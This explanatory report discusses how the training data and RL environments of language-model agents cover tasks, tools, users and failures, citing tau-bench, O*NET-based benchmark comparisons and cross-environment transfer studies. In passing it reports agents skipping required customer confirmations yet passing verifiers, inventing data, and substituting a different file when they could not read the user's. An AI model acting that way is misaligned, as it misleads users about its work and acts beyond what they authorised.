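# Coverage of tasks, tools, users and failures in the training data of language-model agents

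## What an agent's training set has to cover

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling software tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Agents write code, search records, book travel and answer customers. Developers train them on recorded examples of such work, or let them practise it in simulated systems and reinforce what succeeds. Either way, the training includes only some of the tasks, tools, users and failures that an agent could encounter. Coverage concerns which ones the training leaves out and whether those omissions cause problems once real people use the agent.

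### One agent and one order

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated online shop with 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change the records. Suppose a customer asks to swap the glass water bottle in her order for a steel one. The agent asks for her email address and calls a tool that finds her account. It reads the order and checks that the status is still "pending", because the shop's policy forbids changes after that. It looks up which steel bottles are in stock, tells her the price difference and asks how she wants to pay it. It waits for an explicit yes before calling the tool that changes the order. The policy allows this call only once per order.

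A trajectory is the full record of that attempt, including every message, tool call and result. The environment is the system the agent acts in, which consists of the tools, the stored data and the rules for how actions change the data. The harness is the software between the model and the environment. It presents the tools to the model, formats the messages and carries out the calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and harness together.

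A verifier, which can be a program or another model, checks whether the attempt completed the task. In τ-bench, a program compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced, and checks that the agent's replies contain any facts the customer needed. An agent that tells the customer it changed an order still fails if the record is unchanged. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass while breaking the policy, by making the right change without first getting the customer's confirmation.

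Developers use such a setup for training in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce example trajectories. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, the verifier scores them, and an update makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry that builds practice environments, explain that one good trajectory is enough for SFT, whereas common RL methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing when all of them succeed or all of them fail. The methods also differ in coverage, because an SFT dataset fixes in advance every situation the model will see in training, while in RL the developer supplies tasks and environments and the situations that follow depend partly on what the model does.

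### Four parts of a situation

What the agent should do next depends on the task, the tools and stored data, the state of the user, and the errors made so far. Each can vary while the others stay the same.

An agent's training set first has to cover different tasks, which can vary even when the customer, shop and tools stay the same. For example, the customer might want to cancel an order or change its delivery address. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a verifier, and treats new tasks as something a developer can add without changing the environment's rules.

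An agent's success on the same request can depend on the form of its tools. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote tools such as `modify_order` in different forms that kept the possible actions and final records the same. Some versions combined several tools into one, with an extra argument to select the action. Others split a single change into a sequence of calls, in which the agent opens a transaction, enters the details one at a time and commits. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97% across these versions. The stored data can also vary for the same request. For example, the steel bottle may be in stock, sold out, or available only at twice the price.

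User state is what a user knows, wants, feels and has said so far, including what they left out or changed. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, following an instruction the agent cannot see. One instruction describes a sad woman in debt who keeps her messages very short. She wants to return one item and exchange two others, but if only one of those is possible, she wants whichever saves more money. Another customer with the same order might forget to mention the second item, or change their mind halfway through and accept glass as a material. In the spoken version of the test, part of Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, background noise can drown out a caller's "yes". These differences affect what an agent learns. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that agents trained with ideal simulated users learned to proceed even when the confirmation got lost.

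The history of errors is easiest to overlook because it does not appear in any description of the job. Two copies of the bottle conversation could be identical except that in the second, the agent has already sent a wrong item number and received an error message. The order is untouched and the customer has noticed nothing, but the agent now has to read the error, find the right number and try again, which it never had to do in the first copy. A model's own past mistakes can also lead to new ones, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), this effect disappears when the model reasons before answering.

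The parts often change together. A wrong change that goes through alters the stored data and the history, and probably the customer's mood. Separating the parts still helps dataset builders see what a large dataset can lack. Ten thousand flawless trajectories may cover hundreds of tasks and dozens of shops and still include no situation in which an error has already happened.

Other divisions are possible, and the vocabulary is unsettled. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts users as part of the environment. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows a scheme from robotics and sorts the mismatches between training and use into observation, action, transition and reward. Under that scheme, a customer's typing errors and the wording of a tool's description both count as observations.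 This grouping is useful for injecting faults into a benchmark, but less useful for deciding whether to spend money on better simulated customers or on more tools. The robotics scheme does draw attention to delay and expense, which the four-part description can hide. This report includes them in the task, as part of what counts as doing it well.

### Distributions, coverage and three gaps

The target distribution is the range and frequency of situations the agent will meet in use, and the training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in its training data or practice. Developers sometimes publish a partial description of the training distribution. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 41% of the RL tasks had a single user message and 59% involved follow-up questions to a simulated user, and that the harness presented the tools in one of two ways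 with equal probability.

The two distributions can differ while the right response to each situation stays the same. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines as a change in the inputs without a change in the task. This happens when a shop's customers become less patient. If the shop abolishes returns, however, the right response changes, so its old trajectories now show the wrong behaviour and adding more of them would make things worse.

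Coverage is how far the training distribution includes, with enough weight, the situations and behaviours that matter in the target distribution. The idea is older than agents. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, proposed it for tables of records about people, after image software trained on too few dark-skinned faces had failed on them. They call a description, such as a given sex and age group, covered if the number of records that match it reaches a threshold, and they mention about 30 as a rule of thumb. That number comes from survey statistics, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for trajectories, which differ from one another in far more ways than rows in a table. Their main point, which does apply to trajectories, is that even a perfectly representative training set can be inadequate, because rare cases are just as rare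 in it.

A dataset can fall short in three ways:

- **The situation is absent.** No trajectory contains a customer who withdraws her consent after giving it.
- **The situation is present but rare.** Such customers appear in five trajectories out of 1,000, and the other 995 dominate what the model learns.
- **The parts appear only separately.** A hundred trajectories contain a change of mind and a hundred others contain a failed tool call, but in none does the customer change her mind while the agent is dealing with the failure.

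A training set can lack a situation entirely, contain too few examples of it, or lack certain combinations of situations, and these gaps need different remedies. Developers can find rare situations by counting the examples in each category, then collect more or give the existing ones more weight. Counting reveals an absent situation only if the designer already has a category for it, so someone may have to discover the situation before anyone can add it. Counting one category at a time also misses absent combinations, because each category can have enough examples on its own.

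Whether a missing combination does harm is less predictable. *CompoWorld* (2026) cites web tasks where strong performance on individual tasks did not reliably transfer to combinations of them. With Liu and colleagues' rewritten tools, however, training on individual changes helped with new combinations of changes, though not with new kinds of change.

### Quality, ability and what the model already knows

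Coverage is different from data quality. A dataset with 500 conversations in which the customer changes her mind covers that situation well, but if the agent ignores her and carries out the original request in half of them, those examples are bad. A reviewer can find them by checking each trajectory against the shop's policy. To find a coverage gap, the reviewer has to compare the whole dataset with the work the agent will face, because every trajectory in it may be excellent. The two problems can interact. A developer who uses the verifier that ignores missing confirmations and keeps every attempt that passes will collect plenty of order changes, but some of them will teach the agent not to ask for confirmation.

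A model can also fail for lack of ability. In one τ-bench conversation, the customer wanted a less bright lamp and preferred a mains adapter to batteries or USB power. The agent, built on a 2024 model, failed to find the one lamp in the inventory that fitted the request. More lamp exchanges in the training data might have fixed this, or the model might have been too weak at comparing a long list against several preferences. The failure looks the same in both cases, so the developer can only identify the cause by adding data and measuring the effect, or by trying a stronger model on the same task.

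What an agent's training set has to cover also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining text includes complaints, apologies, refund policies and programs that handle errors, so a model may deal properly with an angry customer even if the agent data contain no such customers. A gap in the dataset therefore does not always lead to a gap in behaviour, and the same dataset can be adequate for one model and too thin for another.

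This applies especially strictly to RL, which can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a fixed sentence with an all-or-nothing reward. A model that already produced the sentence about 3.5% of the time learned it, but a smaller one that produced it about 0.5% of the time did not. Similarly, the shop agent will learn little from a thousand practice tasks with a failing tool if it never tries a sensible repair. Partial credit can get around this by rewarding the model for coming closer, even when it almost never fully succeeds. Some theorists use the word "coverage" for this property of the model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure whether a pretrained model gives enough probability to good responses.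 Below, the word refers to the training distribution unless the text says otherwise.

### Why the weights matter

An invented example shows how the frequencies of situations turn into an overall result. Suppose that 70% of the shop's conversations are ordinary requests, that in 20% the customer changes her mind, and that in 10% a tool fails. The groups do not overlap. The agent succeeds in 90%, 40% and 20% of them respectively. If $w_i$ is the share of group $i$ in the target distribution and $s_i$ the success rate there, overall success is

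$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i = 0.70 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.40 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.73.$$

| Group (invented figures) | Share of use | Success rate | Points contributed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 70% | 90% | 63 | 7 |
| Customer changes her mind | 20% | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| Tool fails | 10% | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| All conversations | 100% | 73% | 73 | 27 |

Improving the success rate in one group of conversations raises the overall rate by the improvement times the group's share of all conversations. Raising success on ordinary requests from 90% to 93% adds 0.70 × 3 = 2.1 points, while raising it from 40% to 60% where customers change their minds adds 0.20 × 20 = 4 points. Tool failures occur in only a tenth of conversations but lead to more failed conversations than all the ordinary requests.

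This doesn't prove that the developer should work on changes of mind first. The 20-point improvement may need far more data than the 3-point one, or less, and the formula doesn't include the resources each would take. It also counts all failures equally, although charging a customer twice is worse than asking her to call back. Finally, it assumes that training on one group doesn't affect performance on the others, which the developer would have to check.

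The weights must come from the target distribution. Suppose the developer's data are 95% ordinary requests, 4% changes of mind and 1% tool failures, and the test tasks are held out from the same collection. The agent will score 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 87%, on the test, but will succeed 73% of the time in the shop.

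## Describing the work the agent will be given

Before collecting any data, the shop's developer has to write down what people will ask the agent to do and how often. For a single shop with a few kinds of request, a month of customer-service records may be enough. An agent for general office work is harder to plan for because nobody keeps a list of everything office workers do. The closest thing is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about a thousand occupations in roughly 18,800 short task statements.

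### Domains and skills

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) turns O\*NET into two lists that a dataset builder can reuse. The domain list sorts work by job. It divides 23 job families, such as business and financial operations, into occupations, such as accountant, and then into tasks, such as preparing adjusting journal entries. The skill list sorts work by activity, whatever the job, into four broad categories (information input, mental processes, interacting with others and work output) and 41 specific activities. The water-bottle exchange has one place in the domain list, under office and administrative support, but several in the skill list, because the agent looks up an order, talks to a customer and changes a record.

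The developer crosses the list of job families with the list of skills to make a grid, then enters an expected frequency in each cell. The developer should mark a cell "unknown" if there is no evidence for it, because a zero will later look like a finding. The skill list guards against a dataset that covers twenty job families but contains only lookup tasks.

Choosing tasks by the skills they require can also keep their number manageable. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) started from 2,131 computer tasks in 287 occupations and identified five shared skills (data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design). They represented these skills with 16 long tasks, some taken from an existing test set. They estimate that the five skills are relevant to 71.9% of the daily tasks in those occupations. However, they chose only skills that seemed feasible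 to automate, and the five don't include dealing with other people.

O\*NET also has gaps. It describes paid work, but in the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classed about 35% of weekday conversations with its Claude models and just under 50% of weekend ones as personal. O\*NET also lacks data on how often customers change their minds or an agent's tools fail, so developers have to get those frequencies elsewhere.

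### Four ways to weight the same work

Suppose the shop wants one agent for four kinds of work and can afford 1,000 training tasks. All the figures here are invented. Staff already use an off-the-shelf agent, and its log contains 70% requests to fix the website's code, 25% about customers' orders, 4% about planning stock and rotas, and 1% about supplier contracts. Of the shop's 100 staff, 10 write code, 60 answer customers, 25 plan and 5 check contracts, at hourly pay of \$60, \$20, \$64 and \$120. A failed job costs the shop \$10, \$20, \$75 and \$500 respectively. If $v_i$ is the value attached to work of kind $i$, the developer collects

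$$n_i = 1000 \times \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

tasks of that kind. The value can be the share of requests, the number of staff, staff multiplied by pay, or the share of requests multiplied by the cost of a failure.

| Training tasks (invented figures) | By requests | By staff | By wages | By cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website code | 700 | 100 | 150 | 350 |
| Customers' orders | 250 | 600 | 300 | 250 |
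| Stock and rotas | 40 | 250 | 400 | 150 |
| Supplier contracts | 10 | 50 | 150 | 250 |

Contracts get 10 tasks or 250 depending on how the developer weights different kinds of work, a choice that many developers probably never make explicitly. Weighting by requests suits a developer who wants today's users to see fewer failures. Weighting by staff numbers reflects how people spend their working time, including on work they have never brought to an agent. Weighting by wages also takes rough account of economic value. From the figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), managers hold 7.2% of US jobs but earn about 14.9% of all wages (11.13 million people at an average of \$145,260, out of a total of roughly \$10.85 trillion). Switching from jobs to wages would roughly double the amount of management data.

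Harm is the hardest of the four to estimate. The last column assumes that the agent fails equally often at everything, which is unlikely, and someone has to judge how bad each failure would be. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) uses a scale from O\*NET, which asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money, and treats occupations that score above 75 out of 100 as high-stakes. Because the score applies to a whole occupation, a tool that books a surgeon's meetings could count as high-stakes. Looking at individual actions avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A random sample of a thousand actions would contain about eight of these.

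A sensible compromise is to include each kind of work as often as it is expected to occur in use, but set a minimum for any kind where failure would have serious consequences. The plan should record frequency and severity of failure in separate columns, because the developer will need the unadjusted frequencies again to estimate how often the finished agent succeeds.

### Agent benchmarks and the US labour market

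Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used their two lists to compare published agent benchmarks, the shared test sets developers use to measure their agents, with the work Americans do. They gathered 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, that place the agent in an interactive environment and include at least some real work. Many of the larger benchmarks repeat similar tasks, so the researchers drew tasks in batches of five until new batches added almost no new categories, which left 10,288 tasks. They then used the language model GPT-5 to label each task, based on its instructions, with every path through the two lists that applied to it. A path runs from a broad category down to a specific entry.

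They define coverage as

$$c(\mathcal{E}, T) = \frac{|\varphi(\mathcal{E})|}{|\mathcal{P}(T)|},$$

where $\varphi(\mathcal{E})$ is the set of different paths that the tasks $\mathcal{E}$ map to and $\mathcal{P}(T)$ is the set of all paths in the list $T$. Together the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain list and 85.4% of the skill list. Skill coverage is higher because one task can involve several activities while staying within one kind of job. Although the formula refers to full paths, the domain percentages all move in steps of 1/23 and nearly all the skill percentages in steps of 1/41. The totals therefore appear to mean 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities.

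A benchmark's size has little to do with how many job families it covers. WebShop has 12,251 shopping tasks and covers two job families, while GDPval covers 11 with 220 tasks chosen for their economic value. The other 42 benchmarks combined add only two more.

The mapping did reasonably well in Wang and colleagues' checks. GPT-5 found a valid place for 91.2% of tasks in the domain list and 95.5% in the skill list. According to the main text, two annotators examined 90 tasks, and their agreement with the model was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. The appendix instead describes three graduate students, 20 tasks from each benchmark, and agreement of 92% and 93%. Reshuffling the sampled tasks 500 times made little difference to when the sampling stopped. An error rate of up to one in ten doesn't threaten the broad pattern, but it does make very small shares unreliable. Some of the disagreements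 also concern the category that dominates the results. For example, "build a music recommendation system" could count as media work or as computing.

Computing and mathematical work, mostly programming, makes up by far the largest share of benchmark examples, but Wang and colleagues put it at 7.6% of US employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) gives 3.4%, which makes the gap between benchmarks and employment even larger. Wang and colleagues' figure might be higher because they weighted each occupation by how much of its work is digital, as they do elsewhere, though they describe it as a share of total employment.

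Management is the most striking gap. A language model classed 88% of management work as digital, but only 1.4% of benchmark examples cover it. Legal work (70% digital) has 0.3% of examples, and architecture and engineering (71% digital) has 0.7%. Coverage of skills is also uneven. Getting information and working with computers have a disproportionate share of the examples, but they represent only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how important the activity is to it. Very few examples involve interacting with others, which is part of most jobs.

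Wang and colleagues attribute this to benchmark builders favouring convenient work, which they can describe in a short instruction and verify easily. The explanation is plausible, although Wang and colleagues didn't measure how verifiable each domain is. A program can check the shop's database by comparing it with the correct one, but it can't check a plan to close the warehouse on Mondays this way.

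### From benchmarks to training data

The study examined benchmarks, so it doesn't establish that agents have had too little training in management and law. It argues that benchmarks also shape the tasks on which developers train, which is probably true, but AI companies also have private data and buy practice environments from the industry that Barber and Denain described. Still, there is reason to expect a similar skew in private RL data. RL needs a verifier for every task, so the convenience that attracts benchmark builders to programming should also attract the builders of training environments.

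The 56.5% figure is also a weak measure of coverage for training. A job family counts as covered if it has even one example, so management and law both count. The figure may also understate coverage, because the list includes physical work and military occupations, and a software agent may have little to do in some of the ten missing families. The result depends heavily on how finely the categories divide the work and how many examples each category needs to count as covered. When Stein matched 177,436 published agent tools to O\*NET's 18,796 individual tasks, 2,060 tasks (11%) had at least one tool and 766 (4%) had at least ten. Stein cautions that the matching is less reliable at this level of detail, but the drop from 11% to 4% comes only from raising the threshold.

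Training in programming might also help agents with other work. A 2025 comparison by Wang, Shao and colleagues gives this some support by showing that agents use programming in other domains. They gave 48 human workers and four agent set-ups the same 16 tasks, and the agents wrote programs for essentially all of them, even for designing a logo or a web page, where people used visual tools. The agents' results were worse than the humans', however, and agents sometimes invented data or, when they couldn't read a file the user had supplied, found a different file to use. Those agents ran on models that are now well out of date, and current ones may do much better. Learning to write good code would still not teach an agent when to consult a colleague, and whether practice in one environment helps in another has to be tested separately.

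Agents can also perform poorly on work that makes up a large share of the benchmarks. In the agent trajectories that Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues collected, agents struggled with interacting with others, which has few examples, and also with information input, which includes one of the two most heavily tested activities.

### What people use agents for

Employment is the right comparison only for a developer whose agent should serve the whole labour market. Records of actual use look very different from employment. Stein tracked tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, and collected figures from other studies of use. In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed traffic through its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software.

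| What the figures count | Computing and mathematical | Office and administrative |
|---|---|---|
| US jobs, May 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| Queries to Perplexity's browser agent, July–October 2025 (Stein) | 30.4% | 5.0% |
| Claude API traffic, November 2025 (Anthropic) | 46% | 13% |
| Text processed through the model marketplace OpenRouter, May–November 2025 (Stein) | 58.0% | 3.0% |
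| Published agent tools, to February 2026 (Stein) | 65.8% | 2.9% |
| Downloads of agent tools, to February 2026 (Stein) | 92.0% | 1.1% |

Part of the spread comes from what is counted. A download records an installation, and Stein warns that downloads may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. Counting tool calls gives more weight to long jobs, because a programming job that edits the same file thirty times contributes thirty calls. In the Anthropic study of agent autonomy, software engineering made up nearly 50% of 998,481 sampled calls and no other field exceeded a few percent, but these shares don't measure how many jobs people bring in each field.

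The period a log covers also matters. In the June edition, Anthropic reports that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anyone relying on a log from one week in May would badly underestimate how much tax work an accounting agent will be given.

In each of these counts of use, computing's share is at least roughly nine times its share of US jobs. The benchmarks therefore resemble current use much more closely than they resemble employment, which is a better reason for their emphasis on computing than convenience. Somebody making a coding agent can leave management out of the training data without loss. For a general office agent, the usage figures would show whether management can be left out only if the tasks people brought to agents were representative of their work.

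### Why usage logs mislead

Usage logs don't reliably show what work an agent will be given, because people stop asking for what it does badly. Anthropic makes this point in the January edition when it compares its own records with METR's tests. METR's researchers assign every model the same fixed set of tasks, while Claude's users choose what to bring. If users avoid jobs they expect Claude to fail at, the success rate in the log will be higher than its success rate on all the jobs they might have brought, and difficult work will look rare.

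In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude conversations by people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than those of newer users. The advantage was closer to 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 with further controls such as country and choice of model. So part of the raw difference seems to come from which tasks people bring. The rest could be skill, but Anthropic notes that people who signed up a year earlier and then quit are missing from the data, and they may well be the ones for whom Claude worked worst.

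Public agent configurations show a similar pattern. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) compared about 888,000 skill files, which are written instructions for an agent to carry out a routine, with O\*NET's task statements. The files tended to match an occupation more closely if existing AI tools could already speed up its tasks, and this measure of availability alone accounted for 44% of the variation between occupations. Well-paid occupations that require a master's degree matched less closely than the availability of tools would predict. Lee and colleagues suggest that such work may be difficult to specify in advance, or that professionals may be choosing not to hand it over. In either case, the files under-represent work that people do.

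Usage logs can miss much of the work that users do, including management. When Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their sessions, managers made up 23% of the respondents, against 7% of US employment, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. The managers were using Claude for other things. Many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks, which is consistent with their having tried AI for management tasks or having decided not to try. The survey doesn't show which, and some managers may have had other work to do.

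The shop's developer likewise can't tell why only 1% of requests are about contracts. Contracts may seldom come up, or the staff may have tried the agent twice, got a bad answer and gone back to reading the contracts themselves. The developer could ask staff to note every job they do for a few weeks, including the ones they keep from the agent and why, and then run the agent on a random sample of those jobs. This would give a frequency and a failure rate that don't depend on what staff already trust the agent to do. A developer who instead collects tasks in the log's proportions will get 700 coding tasks and 10 contracts, and the next log may well contain even fewer contracts.

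## Choosing tasks and environments

After deciding how much of each kind of work to include, the shop's developer has to choose where the agent will practise it. The developer could put all 1,000 training tasks into one faithful copy of the shop's system, or build ten simulated shops with different tools and rules and write 100 tasks for each.

### More tasks or more environments

Zhang and colleagues note that researchers use "environment scaling" for three different activities: collecting more trajectories for the same tasks, writing more tasks for the same environment, and building new environments. A new environment has different rules, and they count what the agent sees and the feedback it gets as part of those rules. Exchanging the bottle when the steel version is sold out is a new task, while a shop whose tools require a confirmation code before every change is a new environment.

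Environments count as different only if the agent can observe the difference. Two shops that run on different database software but respond identically to every call count as the same environment. Zhang and colleagues also exclude some generators that seem to produce environments. For example, they class InfiniteWeb, which generates websites, as a source of tasks because its checks ensure only that the pages and paths needed for particular tasks work. A developer who buys "500 environments" could apply the same test and, if they differ only in product names and page text, count them as additional tasks rather than separate environments.

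In a position paper without experiments, Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent will cope with unfamiliar rules only if it has trained under many different ones. They concede that adding tasks may bring most of the practical benefit where the tools and rules stay the same. A shop with one stable system is such a case, although even there they suggest training on close variants of the real system to make the agent less brittle. An agent sold to hundreds of shops will keep encountering tools it has never seen, so its developer needs to know how far training in one environment helps in another.

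### Training in one environment and testing in five

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured this with five text environments.

| Environment | What the agent does | Actions | Reward | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Finds a product that fits a request | 2 | Graded | Structured pages; needs background knowledge |
| SearchQA | Answers questions using a search engine | 2 | All or nothing | Structured results; needs background knowledge; strict about valid actions |
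| TextCraft | Crafts Minecraft items | 3 | All or nothing | Strict about valid actions |
| ALFWorld | Does household chores | 13 | All or nothing | Strict about valid actions |
| BabyAI | Moves around a grid world | 10 | Graded | Lists the valid actions at every step |

They took two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B). They trained a separate copy of each in each environment with RL, sampling eight attempts per task, and then tested every copy in all five. The scores are success rates averaged over eight attempts at each test task. These are the results for the 7B model, with the training environment's own score in bold:

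| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.13 |
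| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.23 |

Training in WebShop raised the agent's score by 57.9 points in WebShop and by an average of 4.75 points in the other four environments. Across all five 7B agents, the average gain was about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. The corresponding gains for the 3B model were 51 and 3.3 points.

The 3.4-point average overstates the typical gain, because more than 60% of the 7B model's total gain in environments it wasn't trained in came from tests in BabyAI, where every agent improved. Without those tests, the average is about 1.7 points. In SearchQA and ALFWorld, agents trained in other environments did no better on average than the untrained model. The test sets contain only 90 to 400 tasks, so a difference of a point or two in any one cell means little.

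Training in SearchQA added 18.5 points in WebShop, the largest gain in an environment not used for training. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the customer's whole request into the search box and got irrelevant products, while the agent trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right item. Training in WebShop, however, added only 2.1 points in SearchQA.

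Training in one environment can also make an agent worse in another. After RL in BabyAI, the 7B model's success rate in WebShop fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI supplies at every step, and struggled to choose valid actions without it. This may be part of the explanation, but none of the other environments supplies such a list, and the same agent improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld. The effects also differed for the 3B model, whose WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4% after BabyAI training while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2% to 4.5%. A developer therefore can't predict the damage from the training environment alone.

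### Which differences weaken transfer

Xi and colleagues link weak transfer to differences in background knowledge, observation format and permitted actions. They suggest that skills carry over easily to TextCraft and BabyAI because those environments require little background knowledge. They attribute the poor transfer to SearchQA and ALFWorld to strict checks on actions and uninformative feedback. For example, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action.

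The paper's list of environment features doesn't support so simple an explanation. TextCraft and ALFWorld match on every feature listed. Both are strict about actions, give all-or-nothing rewards, supply no list of valid actions, need no special knowledge and return unstructured text. Yet TextCraft was one of the easiest environments to transfer to and ALFWorld one of the hardest. Something else must matter, perhaps ALFWorld's larger set of actions or its unhelpful error message. The number of training tasks also varied, from 444 in TextCraft to 4,000 in SearchQA. Because the five environments differ in so many ways, we can't tell which difference is responsible.

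The errors give some hints about what fails to carry over. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort failed attempts into eight types. In WebShop, "state or memory inconsistency", such as forgetting earlier results or repeating finished steps, made up 4.3% of failures for the agent trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. In SearchQA, guessing or making up an answer instead of searching was common for both (23.8% and 21.2% of failures), so training there hadn't removed the habit. In every setting, more than 10% of failures involved an agent that confidently treated the task as finished without checking. Xi and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence that arises after training, but they compared trained agents only with one another, so their results don't establish that training caused it.

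A cleaner way to find the cause is to change one feature and keep the rest. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* did this by rewriting the form of its shop tools. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, changed the amount of text an agent has to read. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B with RL in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The model seemed to keep more of its abilities in the other environments when its training environment had longer observations and tasks that took more steps. Realism was a poor guide, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, harmed performance in the other environments less than training on ALFWorld's household chores.

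Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, so the researchers ran an experiment. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to the observations, such as the colour of a wall, but kept the task, actions and reward the same. The combined success rate in the other environments rose in all six combinations of starting model and training environment tested. The relative increases, calculated from the individual scores, ranged from 6% to 33%. This is good evidence that an agent keeps more of its ability when it has had to pick out what matters during training. Most scores were still lower than before RL, so the added text mainly reduced the loss of ability.

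Liu and colleagues found more damage overall than Xi and colleagues. For one of their two starting models, success fell in all 12 tests outside the training environment. The two studies used different models and different sets of environments, and nobody has established which difference explains the disagreement. Both used models far smaller than those behind today's leading agents. Those larger models may lose less or have less to gain.

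### Easy and hard tasks

Transfer is much stronger within one environment. Xi and colleagues classed tasks as easy or hard by how often the untrained 7B model solved them, then trained on one group and tested on both. After training only on WebShop's easy tasks, the 7B model solved 77.5% of the hard ones, up from 17.4%. An agent can apparently apply what it has learned about a shop's tools to more demanding requests. This supports the concession by Zhang and colleagues about fixed domains, and a developer may therefore not need many examples of the most difficult orders.

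Whether easy or hard tasks make better practice seems to depend on the model. Xi and colleagues conclude that hard tasks generally help more. Training on hard tasks gave the 7B model the higher overall score in four of five environments, but the 3B model did better with easy tasks in three of the five. A likely reason is that the 3B model solved only 2.3% of TextCraft's hard tasks before training, so RL would have had few successes to reinforce at first.

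Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks first and then on hard ones, but this order gave the best overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment. Where it beat an ordinary mixture of easy and hard tasks, the margin was less than 3 points. A developer who already has a mixture would probably gain little by sorting it by difficulty.

Extra help at the start of training may be more useful when the untrained model can barely begin the tasks. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents in environments that present their state as images. At first they added text descriptions, hints and explicit rules, then withdrew this help in stages as the agent improved. Within each stage, they also made the puzzles larger. For a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the score in unfamiliar multi-turn environments from 12.2 to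 16.8. Gradually withdrawing the help and enlarging the puzzles each improved results on its own.

### One environment after another, or all together

A developer with several environments can train an agent in them one at a time or mix their tasks. Training in sequence can make the agent forget what it learned in earlier environments. Xi and colleagues tested all 20 ordered pairs of their environments with the 7B model and reported little forgetting. For example, an agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5% in TextCraft, while its WebShop score fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%.

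After training in the second environment, the agent's score in the first fell by an average of 2 points, but its TextCraft score fell from 80.9% to 71.6% after training in SearchQA. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the agent also scored lower in the second environment than a model trained only there. The largest gap was in BabyAI, where the agent trained first in ALFWorld scored 75.6%, compared with 88.8% for the model trained only in BabyAI.

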